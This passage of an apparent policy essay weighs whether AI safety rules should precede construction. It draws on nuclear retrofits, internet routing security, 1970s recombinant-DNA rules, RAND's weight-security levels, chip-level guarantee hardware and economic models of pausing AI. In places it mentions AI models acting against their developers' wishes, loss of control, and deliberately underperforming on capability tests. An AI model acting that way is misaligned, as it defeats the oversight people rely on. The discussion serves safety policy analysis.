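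Some retrofits took decades or never happened. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing, at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of these problems "resolved" as early as 1978. POGO campaigns for stricter oversight, so it may have overcounted, but even a much smaller backlog would mean that *h* had kept growing long after regulators decided what to do.

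### How much of the cost came from safety rules

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American nuclear plants. Each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of building a plant more than doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, which engineers had expected to get cheaper with practice.

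For one common design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules can add to these costs because inspections and paperwork need engineers and supervisors. The government database behind the figure mentions the spread of safety rules and work that crews had to redo when designs changed, but it also lists poor preparation and low morale. In one survey of six plants, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

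Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate the effect of safety rules only for the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute the rise to three main causes:

- About 30% came from inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work.
- Roughly 30% came from research and redesign. The manufacturer Westinghouse, for example, separated the steel shell from the concrete so that air could cool it in an emergency, and made the steel five times as thick.
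- The remaining 40% or so came from falling productivity that no safety rule directly required.

The first figure probably understates the influence of safety, since Westinghouse redesigned the shell partly for safety. It is also weak evidence about the whole plant, because the containment building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated in 1980 that the amount of material in a nuclear plant had generally grown by 25–50% since the early 1970s, which IFP, a Washington think tank, considers far too little to explain the rise in cost. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* says that in the worst cases builders had to redo work halfway through to meet new standards, but that it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management and design. Cato generally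 opposes regulation, so its caution about blaming regulation is notable.

The record partly supports both sides. The AEC's own advisers were already worried about emergency cooling in 1966, so the agency could have tested it before utilities ordered dozens of plants. People who want law first can therefore cite the rework as a result of ordering reactors before settling the rules. But the agency learned about the danger of cable fires only after one occurred, and opponents can reply that nobody in 1967 would have written a rule about candles and cable seals.

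The comparison with AI is weakest on equipment lifetime. A reactor may run for 40 years or more, whereas a data centre's chips are outdated in about five, so the owner will soon replace them anyway. The comparison holds better for the building's walls and cable routes, which last much longer than the chips.

### An internet that trusted every network

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. Engineers published the first version of BGP in 1989 without any way to check that a network had a right to the addresses it announced, so a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. In 2008, the main telecoms company in Pakistan tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally cut off much of the world from it for about two hours.

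The main fix, Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), came out in 2012, 23 years after BGP. The holder of an address block signs a record stating which network may announce it. Other networks check announcements against these records when they choose a route, as *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains. Signing took another twelve years to reach most of the internet's older type of addresses, on 1 May 2024, according to Madory and Snijders's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). By 29 June 2026, signed records covered 67.43% of routes, or 1,065,730 out of 1,580,470, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

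A signed record protects a route only where other networks reject announcements that contradict it, and far fewer networks do this than sign records. In early 2026 APNIC (2026), the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, put the rate at 26.6% worldwide, 61.3% in the region that includes the United States and Canada, and 13.2% in its own region. Signing takes little effort and carries little risk, but rejecting routes may cut off legitimate traffic, so many operators put it off, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Their caution is understandable, since the network-monitoring company Kentik reports that a mistake in setting up North Korea's records took the country's tiny internet offline.

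RPKI checks who may announce an address block but not the path that traffic takes to get there, so an attacker can still falsely claim to be next to the rightful network. Engineers have designed a way to check paths, but at the start of 2026 only about 0.5% of networks had published the necessary records, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

Supporters of building first can still count the internet as a success. It spread around the world without secure routing, and most routing failures lasted hours. If its designers had insisted on a secure protocol in 1989, they might have delayed a lot of good to prevent fairly modest harm. *r* was high because so many networks had to cooperate, but *h* was low enough to tolerate. *h* is much less likely to be tolerable when model weights are stolen, because a thief can keep and copy them forever.

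Retrofitting should be easier in AI in one respect, because a handful of companies own most frontier compute. A central decision had a large effect even in internet routing. After China's national registry began publishing records in bulk for the largest internet providers, the share of the country's routes with signed records jumped from 4% to 81%, Kentik reports.

### Genetic rules that started strict

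By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop the most worrying experiments until they could assess the danger. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. It had no legal force, yet scientists universally complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

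About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the halt with rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976. The NIH banned a few kinds of experiment outright and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the laboratory.

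Some people thought the guidelines were too lax. On the day the NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated meeting about a total ban that would have applied to Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

The NIH relaxed the rules as laboratories gained experience and the feared harms failed to appear. The first major changes took effect in 1979, and by about 1982 the agency had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who sat on its advisory committee, estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. His estimate appears in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time.

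Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they included no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to loosen them looked like attempts to break them. Fredrickson objects instead that the early rules restricted experiments so severely that they made the actual risks harder to measure. NIH scientists eventually tested one of the worst fears in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the result far less infectious than the virus.

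The DNA case is good evidence that a government can start with strict rules and relax them later. It also supports Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that are easy to correct, since a laboratory could stop using its airlocks the week the rules changed, whereas a utility had to rebuild part of a power station. But conditions in the 1970s were unusually favourable. Most of the work depended on federal grants, which a scientist could lose by breaking the rules, and few companies had yet invested in it. AI developers fund their own work and have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The biologists' fears also proved exaggerated. If experience with AI is worse than expected, regulators will need to tighten the rules, and the DNA case doesn't show how easy that would be.

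### RAND's five security levels

Whether safety requirements come before or after construction matters most for protecting AI model weights from theft, because theft can't be undone. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
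|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard cloud security, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
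| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection except for production use, eight independent layers |

A company can reach the lower security levels in an existing building, mostly through software, guards and stricter habits. At SL4, RAND does not trust software alone to protect the most sensitive points, so an owner may have to change a data centre's setup. At SL5, companies may have to rethink how they build data centres, which could take years. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

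Hardware limits on outgoing data show why an owner might struggle to add a measure later. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit connection, which carries 1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup> bytes a second, a thief could copy them in

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

If a device lets only one megabyte a second leave the room, the theft takes

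2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 23 days,

which gives the guards much longer to notice. Roughly 200,000 words of ordinary text could still leave every second.

The device is easy to install, but its limit on data transfer may be hard to work under. A developer that trains one model across several sites has to move enormous amounts of data between them, far more than the device would let through. If it has designed its campuses to work together, it would have to give up much of that design to add the limit. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and disruptive.

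They also disagreed about the higher levels in general. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined superpower. If the second group is right, building to SL5 could waste a lot of money.

### What the highest level needs years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. In its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover only measures that take years to prepare, which they say companies cannot retrofit "on short notice". They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

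The proposed building requirements adapt the American government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally with no windows. Shielding must block radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. An owner could install the doors in a finished data centre, but adding shielding and continuous walls might require shutting down the machines and rebuilding the rooms around them.

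Chips take even longer, because manufacturers settle their security features years before selling them. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to protect its own memory and refuse unauthorised code even if an intruder controls the computer it sits in. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the type at Abilene, still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this. Commercial chip makers generally don't try to defend against someone who can open the hardware. A later law can't add these protections to chips that Oracle has already bought.

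The task force wants every company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, once a model is dangerous enough to justify it. It doesn't want them all to operate at that level now. A developer could build shielded walls now and adopt the strictest routines later. In the model, this means taking on a small part of *b* early to reduce *r*. The security standards in Biden's order on federal land could have served the same purpose if companies had signed leases under it.

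The standard is not binding, and its writers may overstate the urgency because they want the industry to adopt SL5. But they thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, which suggests that the companies at least take the problem seriously. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to speed up the work.

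Even a perfectly secure building cannot prevent every leak, because much of what makes a model good is know-how that an employee can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how and proposes a separate set of five security levels. Vetting and training staff can begin after construction, but they cannot undo earlier leaks.

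### Chips that can enforce later rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing hardware early, with rules that can be set later. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

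A check on a large training run might work like this:

1. The guarantee processor on each chip records how much computing the chip does for the run.
2. The processors identify themselves to one another with their secret keys and add up their records.
3. They produce a signed statement that the run used less than a given number of FLOPs.
4. A regulator checks the signature, without seeing the model or the exact total.

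An auditor could use a guarantee processor to learn something about the work a chip was doing, whereas the random challenges that Belfield described would show only that the chip was busy.

The owner, a government or a group of governments could also set rules for the processor to enforce. The processor might halt a training run that passes a threshold without a licence, or encrypt a model so that it works only on approved machines. It could also require an update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrived. A government could therefore keep some control over chips after they ship, when it can no longer refuse an export licence. Regular updates would also make the rules easier to revise than the NIH guidelines of 1976.

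Nobody has yet built a version of the hardware that could withstand attacks by a major state, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure. They also warn that a developer might train its model to do badly on a test of its capabilities. The hardware could plausibly verify that this had not happened, but doing so while keeping the developer's work private would be very difficult. Buyers may have a more basic objection, because whoever controls the updates could switch off another country's data centres. The proposed answer is to publish the whole design for inspection and share control of the rules, but each government would still have to trust the arrangement with some of its most valuable machines.

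Chips sold before such a requirement would lack the hardware, though they might not matter for long. If total capacity triples every year and nobody retires anything, chips installed before the requirement will make up

1 ÷ 3<sup>2</sup> ≈ 11%

of capacity two years later. If capacity grows by only half each year, the share will be 44%. The old chips would also remain powerful in absolute terms, since a campus like Abilene could still train very large models, whatever its share of the world's capacity. At threefold growth, each year of delay also triples the stock of chips that no regulator can check in this way.

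### Which safeguards can wait

| Safeguard | When it is easiest to add | Cost of adding it late |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded, continuous walls | Before construction | Rebuilding rooms and stopping the machines |
| Security and verification in chips | During chip design | Waiting for the next generation |
| Limits on outgoing data | Before planning training across several sites | Giving up some joint training |
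| Monitoring of agents and isolation of tests | Before the first risky run | Usually weeks of work, perhaps with a pause |
| Testing and incident reporting | At any time | Earlier dangers and incidents may stay unknown |
| Approval before release | Before anyone publishes the weights | Nobody can recall the copies |

Lawmakers can impose testing and reporting requirements whatever the data centre's design. If they require tests in 2028, a developer can run them on its next model without altering the building. Missing information is harder to recover. If a company kept no record of what its agents did, it can't supply one when a later law requires reporting.

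Being easy to add later is also a weak reason to postpone a safeguard that is cheap now. Suppose incident reporting costs a developer $1 million a year, and an early warning would prevent $1 billion of damage. Leaving out *r*, waiting for a year makes sense only if the chance of needing that warning is below

$1 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.1%.

These are invented figures, but the late report of the Medicare breach shows that the need is real.

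The choice is harder for shielded buildings and new chips because they may be expensive, and a government has to decide whether to require them before it knows if future models will attract the attackers these measures are meant to stop. It could start by requiring shielding in the next large campus, before the owner pours the concrete, and leave existing campuses alone until their chips need replacing.

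## Whether waiting lowers the risk: what the economic models show

A moratorium delays new campuses, and a rule requiring shielded walls at each one might too. Whether the delay makes anyone safer depends on what people do with the time. Economists have built several models in which a single decision-maker sets the pace for everyone and faces no rivals, and the models' results conflict.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT conclude that society should adopt a risky technology slowly, so that it has time to learn whether the technology is dangerous. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto concludes that faster adoption is often better, because people can learn about the danger only by using the technology. Charles Jones of Stanford weighs faster growth against a chance of extinction, and his answer depends on how much people still gain from getting richer. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner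 show that faster progress can lower the total risk if the world is already in danger and progress would make it safer.

### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be a disaster. If it does, each sector already using it may be unable to switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

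Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident:

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In a simplified version of their rule, a sector should switch once

q − 1 > μ × λ × η × [1 ÷ (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1) × q ÷ (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

Here *q* is the new technology's output relative to the old one's, *η* is the chance of getting stuck with the new technology, *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. The old and new technologies grow at rates g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub>. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, which is the old output that a stuck sector can't return to plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

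Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new technology starts out 20% better than the old one and that there is a 20% chance a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it strikes at a rate of 5% a year. A sector has an even chance of getting stuck, and the damage is one and a half times output. People discount the future at 5% a year, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The sector should then switch after about five years if the new technology improves by 3% a year, or after about seven if it improves by 4%.

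A better technology calls for more patience, because faster growth also makes a disaster worse, and a few years' delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is usually best to go slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies left to themselves would go too fast, because they bear only part of the damage.

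This supports holding AI back, though mainly from use in sectors where it could do the most harm. The model doesn't include data centres or training runs. It also assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

### If only use reveals it

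Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn only from real use. In the example above, the chance of a disaster would then still look like 20% after five years of waiting. On this view, faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence sooner, so "the precautionary argument is turned on its head", as Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* puts it. The case for faster adoption is stronger if users can later give the technology up.

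In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments, instead of adopting everything at once, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Like any learning from use, such experiments are better suited to harms people can recover from than to the theft of model weights. Some of the most useful evidence of 2026 came from internal tests, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, rather than from waiting or adoption.

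*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that can scale a technology up but never back down. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping scale in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A developer that stays below the cap must have its own reason for caution, and because the model assumes it is less careful than the regulator, society can only benefit from its restraint.

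The theorem gives some support to attaching conditions to each stage of expansion, but it doesn't determine how high the cap should be. A regulator who badly misjudged the danger would set the cap at very much the wrong level.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar policy but start from a different problem. In their model, a tax on expected harm fails because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't see what each one believes. The regulator should instead choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial. After a trial, it should either release the system or withdraw it. For a frontier model, this works only if the developer keeps the weights secure during the trial.

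### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones leaves learning out. Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year, and that society can stop using it at any time. Stopping ends the risk but also the extra growth. Society should continue as long as

v < growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10,

where *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of income. Jones starts with *v* at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

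How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, a measure of how quickly additional income loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, *v* increases by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times as rich, and the chance that they have died out along the way is

1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 33%.

At a risk aversion of 2, society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. A small increase in risk aversion thus turns a reckless policy into a cautious one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar shift in a model where the danger rises with consumption. Above a risk aversion of 1, a planner would tolerate very little extinction risk, however much faster the economy grew. But Jones finds that if AI also makes people live much longer, even cautious people may accept a larger risk, because forgoing AI would then mean earlier deaths.

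These models are more useful for deciding whether to build a dangerous AI than for deciding when. In Jones's basic model, nobody learns anything or makes AI safer during a delay, so a society that rejects the risk today has no reason to accept it in ten years. People who want safety law first generally expect the law to reduce the yearly risk. If it does, building AI after a delay might be worth the risk even if building it now isn't.

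### When standing still is dangerous

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk is the risk per month of remaining at a given level of capability, for example that a model already in use is misused or acts against its developer's wishes. Step risk is the risk per unit of capability gained, for example from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

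Let capability *F* run from 0 to 1, and let h(F) be the state risk and k(F) the step risk at each level. Before any safety work, the total hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) ÷ (pace at F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. Speed appears only in the first term. A slower developer spends more months at each level but climbs the same distance.

Suppose that state risk is 1% a month and that the steps together add 0.30 to the hazard. If the transition takes 18 months, the total hazard is 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48, which gives a 38% chance of catastrophe. Taking 36 months raises the chance to 48%, and taking nine lowers it to 32%. Going slowly is therefore more dangerous if nobody uses the extra time to improve safety.

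*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a second reason for speed, from Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the argument. A rich enough society would spend far more on safety. Faster growth makes each year riskier at first, but it brings that spending sooner, so people may live through fewer dangerous years.

Both arguments favour building first, but on conditions that may not hold. The first holds only if the higher level of capability is not itself more dangerous. The second depends on society spending its new wealth on safety, which the companies and governments building fastest have not reliably done so far. But the data-centre moratorium also has a gap, because existing models would stay in use and continue to add state risk for as long as the halt lasted.

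### One laboratory's compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds safety research to this account in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The paper models one laboratory from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

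The equation for progress is

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K),

where *K* is total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive a model of capability *F* is as a researcher. φ rises tenfold over the period because better AI does better research. The square root means that four times the research compute only doubles the speed.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of risk:

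monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e<sup>−S</sup>

In the baseline, the laboratory has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI during the 18 months. Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in that time, or about two months' worth. Under that limit, a constant safety share can be 14.8% instead of 5%, somewhat less than the fifth that OpenAI once promised, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. The chance falls further, to 51%, if the regulator gives safety more than a third of compute at the start and only 5% from halfway up the capability scale. Acting early works better because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less while the models are still comparatively weak. If the baseline chance is 25%, the same approach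 cuts it to 14%.

None of that improvement comes from waiting, since every level of capability arrives on the same date as it would at full speed. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. If customers can give up six times as much, slowing lowers the risk by a further 9 to 16 points, depending on whether customers can use the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end.

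The figures come from an unreviewed scenario based on judgements. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its view that a strict safety regime would reduce the chance to 40%. He treats that regime as a year's pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that reduction. He finds that each month of work at the usual share must remove 8.3% of all later risk. The scenario therefore can't be evidence that safety research works this well. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, that the laboratory obeys, and that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output.

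### How much delay a halt buys

If a law stops training while companies keep installing chips, a laboratory will resume training with more compute than it had when it stopped. Gan's pace equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the halt this compute overhang would undo. The calculations in the rest of this subsection use his inputs and are illustrative.

Compute doubles every six months, so research speed at a constant share, which follows the square root of compute, doubles every twelve. Call the speed at the start 1. By month *t* the laboratory has done

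(12 ÷ ln 2) × (2<sup>t/12</sup> − 1) ≈ 17.3 × (2<sup>t/12</sup> − 1)

months' worth of research at the starting speed. At month 18 this comes to 31.7, which is the amount of research the whole journey takes. The productivity term φ(F) drops out because each level of capability needs the same amount of research whenever the laboratory reaches it.

**Halving research compute throughout.** Speed falls to 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71 of what it would have been. The laboratory finishes when

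0.71 × 17.3 × (2<sup>t/12</sup> − 1) = 31.7,

so 2<sup>t/12</sup> is 3.59 and *t* is 22.1 months. The delay is 4.1 months, a figure that Gan also gives. If compute were not growing, he calculates, it would be 7.5.

**Pausing capability research for the first 12 months while compute grows.** When research starts, the laboratory has four times its original compute and works at twice the original speed:

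17.3 × (2<sup>t/12</sup> − 2) = 31.7

Now 2<sup>t/12</sup> is 3.83 and *t* is 23.2 months. A twelve-month pause has bought 5.2 months.

**Freezing compute for the first 12 months while research continues.** The laboratory does 12 months' worth of research at its starting speed, which leaves 19.7. Compute then starts growing from its original level, and the remaining research takes *u* months:

17.3 × (2<sup>u/12</sup> − 1) = 19.7

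This gives 2<sup>u/12</sup> = 2.14 and *u* = 13.1, so the total is 25.1 months and the delay is 7.1 months. Research continues during the freeze, but the freeze still delays the end by more than the pause does, because the laboratory never recovers the lost year of growth.

On these figures, limiting hardware looks more effective than stopping training for the same length of time. But compute would keep growing after a halt on new construction began, because sites already under way would continue to open. Laboratories commit to most of their compute well before they use it, and a large campus takes one to two years or more to build. If capacity grew for another 12 months and then stayed flat until the research was finished, the laboratory would have 14.3 months' worth of research left at month 12. At double the starting speed, that would take 7.2 months, for a delay of only 1.2 months. The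 Sanders moratorium would take effect sooner because it would also stop work on half-finished buildings.

If factories kept producing chips during a twelve-month freeze and developers could install the whole backlog on the day it ended, the delay would shrink from 7.1 months to 1.8. But after a construction halt, developers would lack finished buildings for many of those chips, so the delay would probably be between those two figures.

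The square root is an assumption, so the table compares it with the case where research speed is proportional to compute, again with 18 months at full speed.

| Policy | Delay, square root | Delay, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Halve research compute throughout | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |
| Pause capability research for 12 months while compute grows | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Freeze compute for 12 months, then resume growth from the same level | 7.1 | 10.4 |
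| The same freeze, with the whole backlog installed at month 12 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Halt construction, so that growth stops only after month 12 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

If research depends heavily on compute, growing compute undoes more of a pause's effect, and a true freeze becomes more powerful. The order of the first two policies changes between the columns, so a legislator choosing between them would need to know how research responds to compute.

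### When a pause lowers the risk

A later finish isn't the same as a safer one. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a month of waiting is worth if the laboratory then carries on exactly as it would have done. Per month, a short pause removes

m × A − w

from the total hazard, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of his baseline this is

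0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117,

which makes an early month very valuable. By month 16 the value has turned negative. The current model is by then dangerous to keep running, and little of the journey remains for new knowledge to protect.

Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario falls in the last three months, so a pause that begins only after clear evidence of danger may come too late to help.

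If safety research instead achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute, and so delays the finish by a year, raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting would suggest. Under the same assumption, a twelve-month pause at the very start lowers the chance by nearly 5 points, because the laboratory waits while its model is fairly harmless and then uses the compute it has accumulated to pass quickly through the dangerous levels. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13.

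The benefit of compute overhang depends on step risk being proportional to speed. If training very large models in quick succession is more dangerous than training them at an ordinary pace, because staff have no time to test one model before starting the next, rapid training after a pause could add more risk than the pause removed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra soon after its predecessor's release gives some reason to worry about this.

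Accumulated compute can also pay for safety work. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the monthly hazard below about 0.05 and let no capability arrive more than a year late. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times that ceiling. Bringing it down takes 17.2 months even if all compute goes to safety, and the regulator has at most 18 + 12 = 30. The two promises are therefore incompatible if safety research is less than

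17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 57%

as productive as he assumes. At 69% one plan works. The laboratory spends a year on nothing but safety, by which time compute has quadrupled, and it can then follow its original path using an eighth of its compute instead of half. Everything else goes to safety, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

Customers would get nothing for two and a half years under this plan, so someone else would have to fund the laboratory. The plan is more useful for showing the limit of what a regulator can promise than as a policy. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, a regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

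### The numbers nobody has measured

| Unknown | Waiting helps more if | Waiting helps less, or does harm, if |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn of harms | Time or testing reveals them | Only widespread use reveals them |
| How much safety research achieves | A month of work removes much of the later risk | It removes little |
| Whether safety knowledge carries over | Methods for today's models work on stronger ones | Each new model needs new methods |
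| Where the danger lies | Mostly in taking new steps | Mostly in keeping present models running |
| How research responds to compute | Speed depends weakly on compute, for a training pause | Speed depends strongly on compute, for a training pause |

The productivity of safety research matters most in Gan's results. Slowing capability research by itself lowers overall risk if that productivity is above about 16% of the value he assumes, and raises it if productivity is below that. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which is plausible, but he gives no figure that a regulator could put into an equation. Researchers can measure whether a model misbehaves less in tests, but they can't yet translate that into a reduction in the chance of losing control of a much stronger model.

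Whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models mainly affects when to pause. If half of it is lost over the full rise in capability, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best start for a year's pause moves from the first month to the tenth. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Even in this case, which favours waiting, better research tools lower the risk by only three more percentage points, and a government that tried to time the pause precisely could easily lose more than that by getting the timing wrong.

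Other unknowns are easier to investigate. Laboratories already have records of how much compute they used and how quickly their models improved, and a regulator could require them to share these. The records would show whether the square root is roughly right, though not conclusively, since researchers tend to get better ideas and more chips at the same time. That would help a legislature decide whether to limit training or chips, even while the risk remained a matter of judgement.

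## Whether one country or company can go slower alone

The models of waiting described so far have a single decision-maker. In practice, a regulator can slow only the developers it governs. Opponents of American safety requirements often argue that slowing those developers would hand the lead to someone less careful, usually China. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rivals are close enough to take the lead.
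2. Rivals would keep going if the leader slowed down.
3. Developers can move their computing to a country with weaker rules.
4. The present leader is more careful than its likely successor.

Therefore a country or company that slows down alone loses its lead without making anyone safer.

The argument against going slower alone depends on the claim that the new leader would be less careful. If the new leader were just as careful, the old one would have lost money and influence, but the danger would be much the same. The argument could still hold if data centres couldn't move, because a foreign rival might catch up anyway. The length of the delay also matters, since a two-month review of a new model uses up at most two months of a lead.

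### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in computing power is much wider. The United States had about 75% of the total performance in Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters, and China had about 15%. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity and is now old.

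Spending plans don't suggest that China is closing the gap in hardware. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese builders, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year, and later said it would spend more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend an average of at least $180 billion each in 2026.

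American export controls explain part of the difference. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The plans for Abilene alone call for 400,000 Nvidia chips, each faster than Huawei's. Kessler had reason to show that the controls worked, and some outside estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher.

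In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But a government that lets its rival buy better chips has a weaker claim that the race is too close for a 30-day safety review.

### How long a leader could stop

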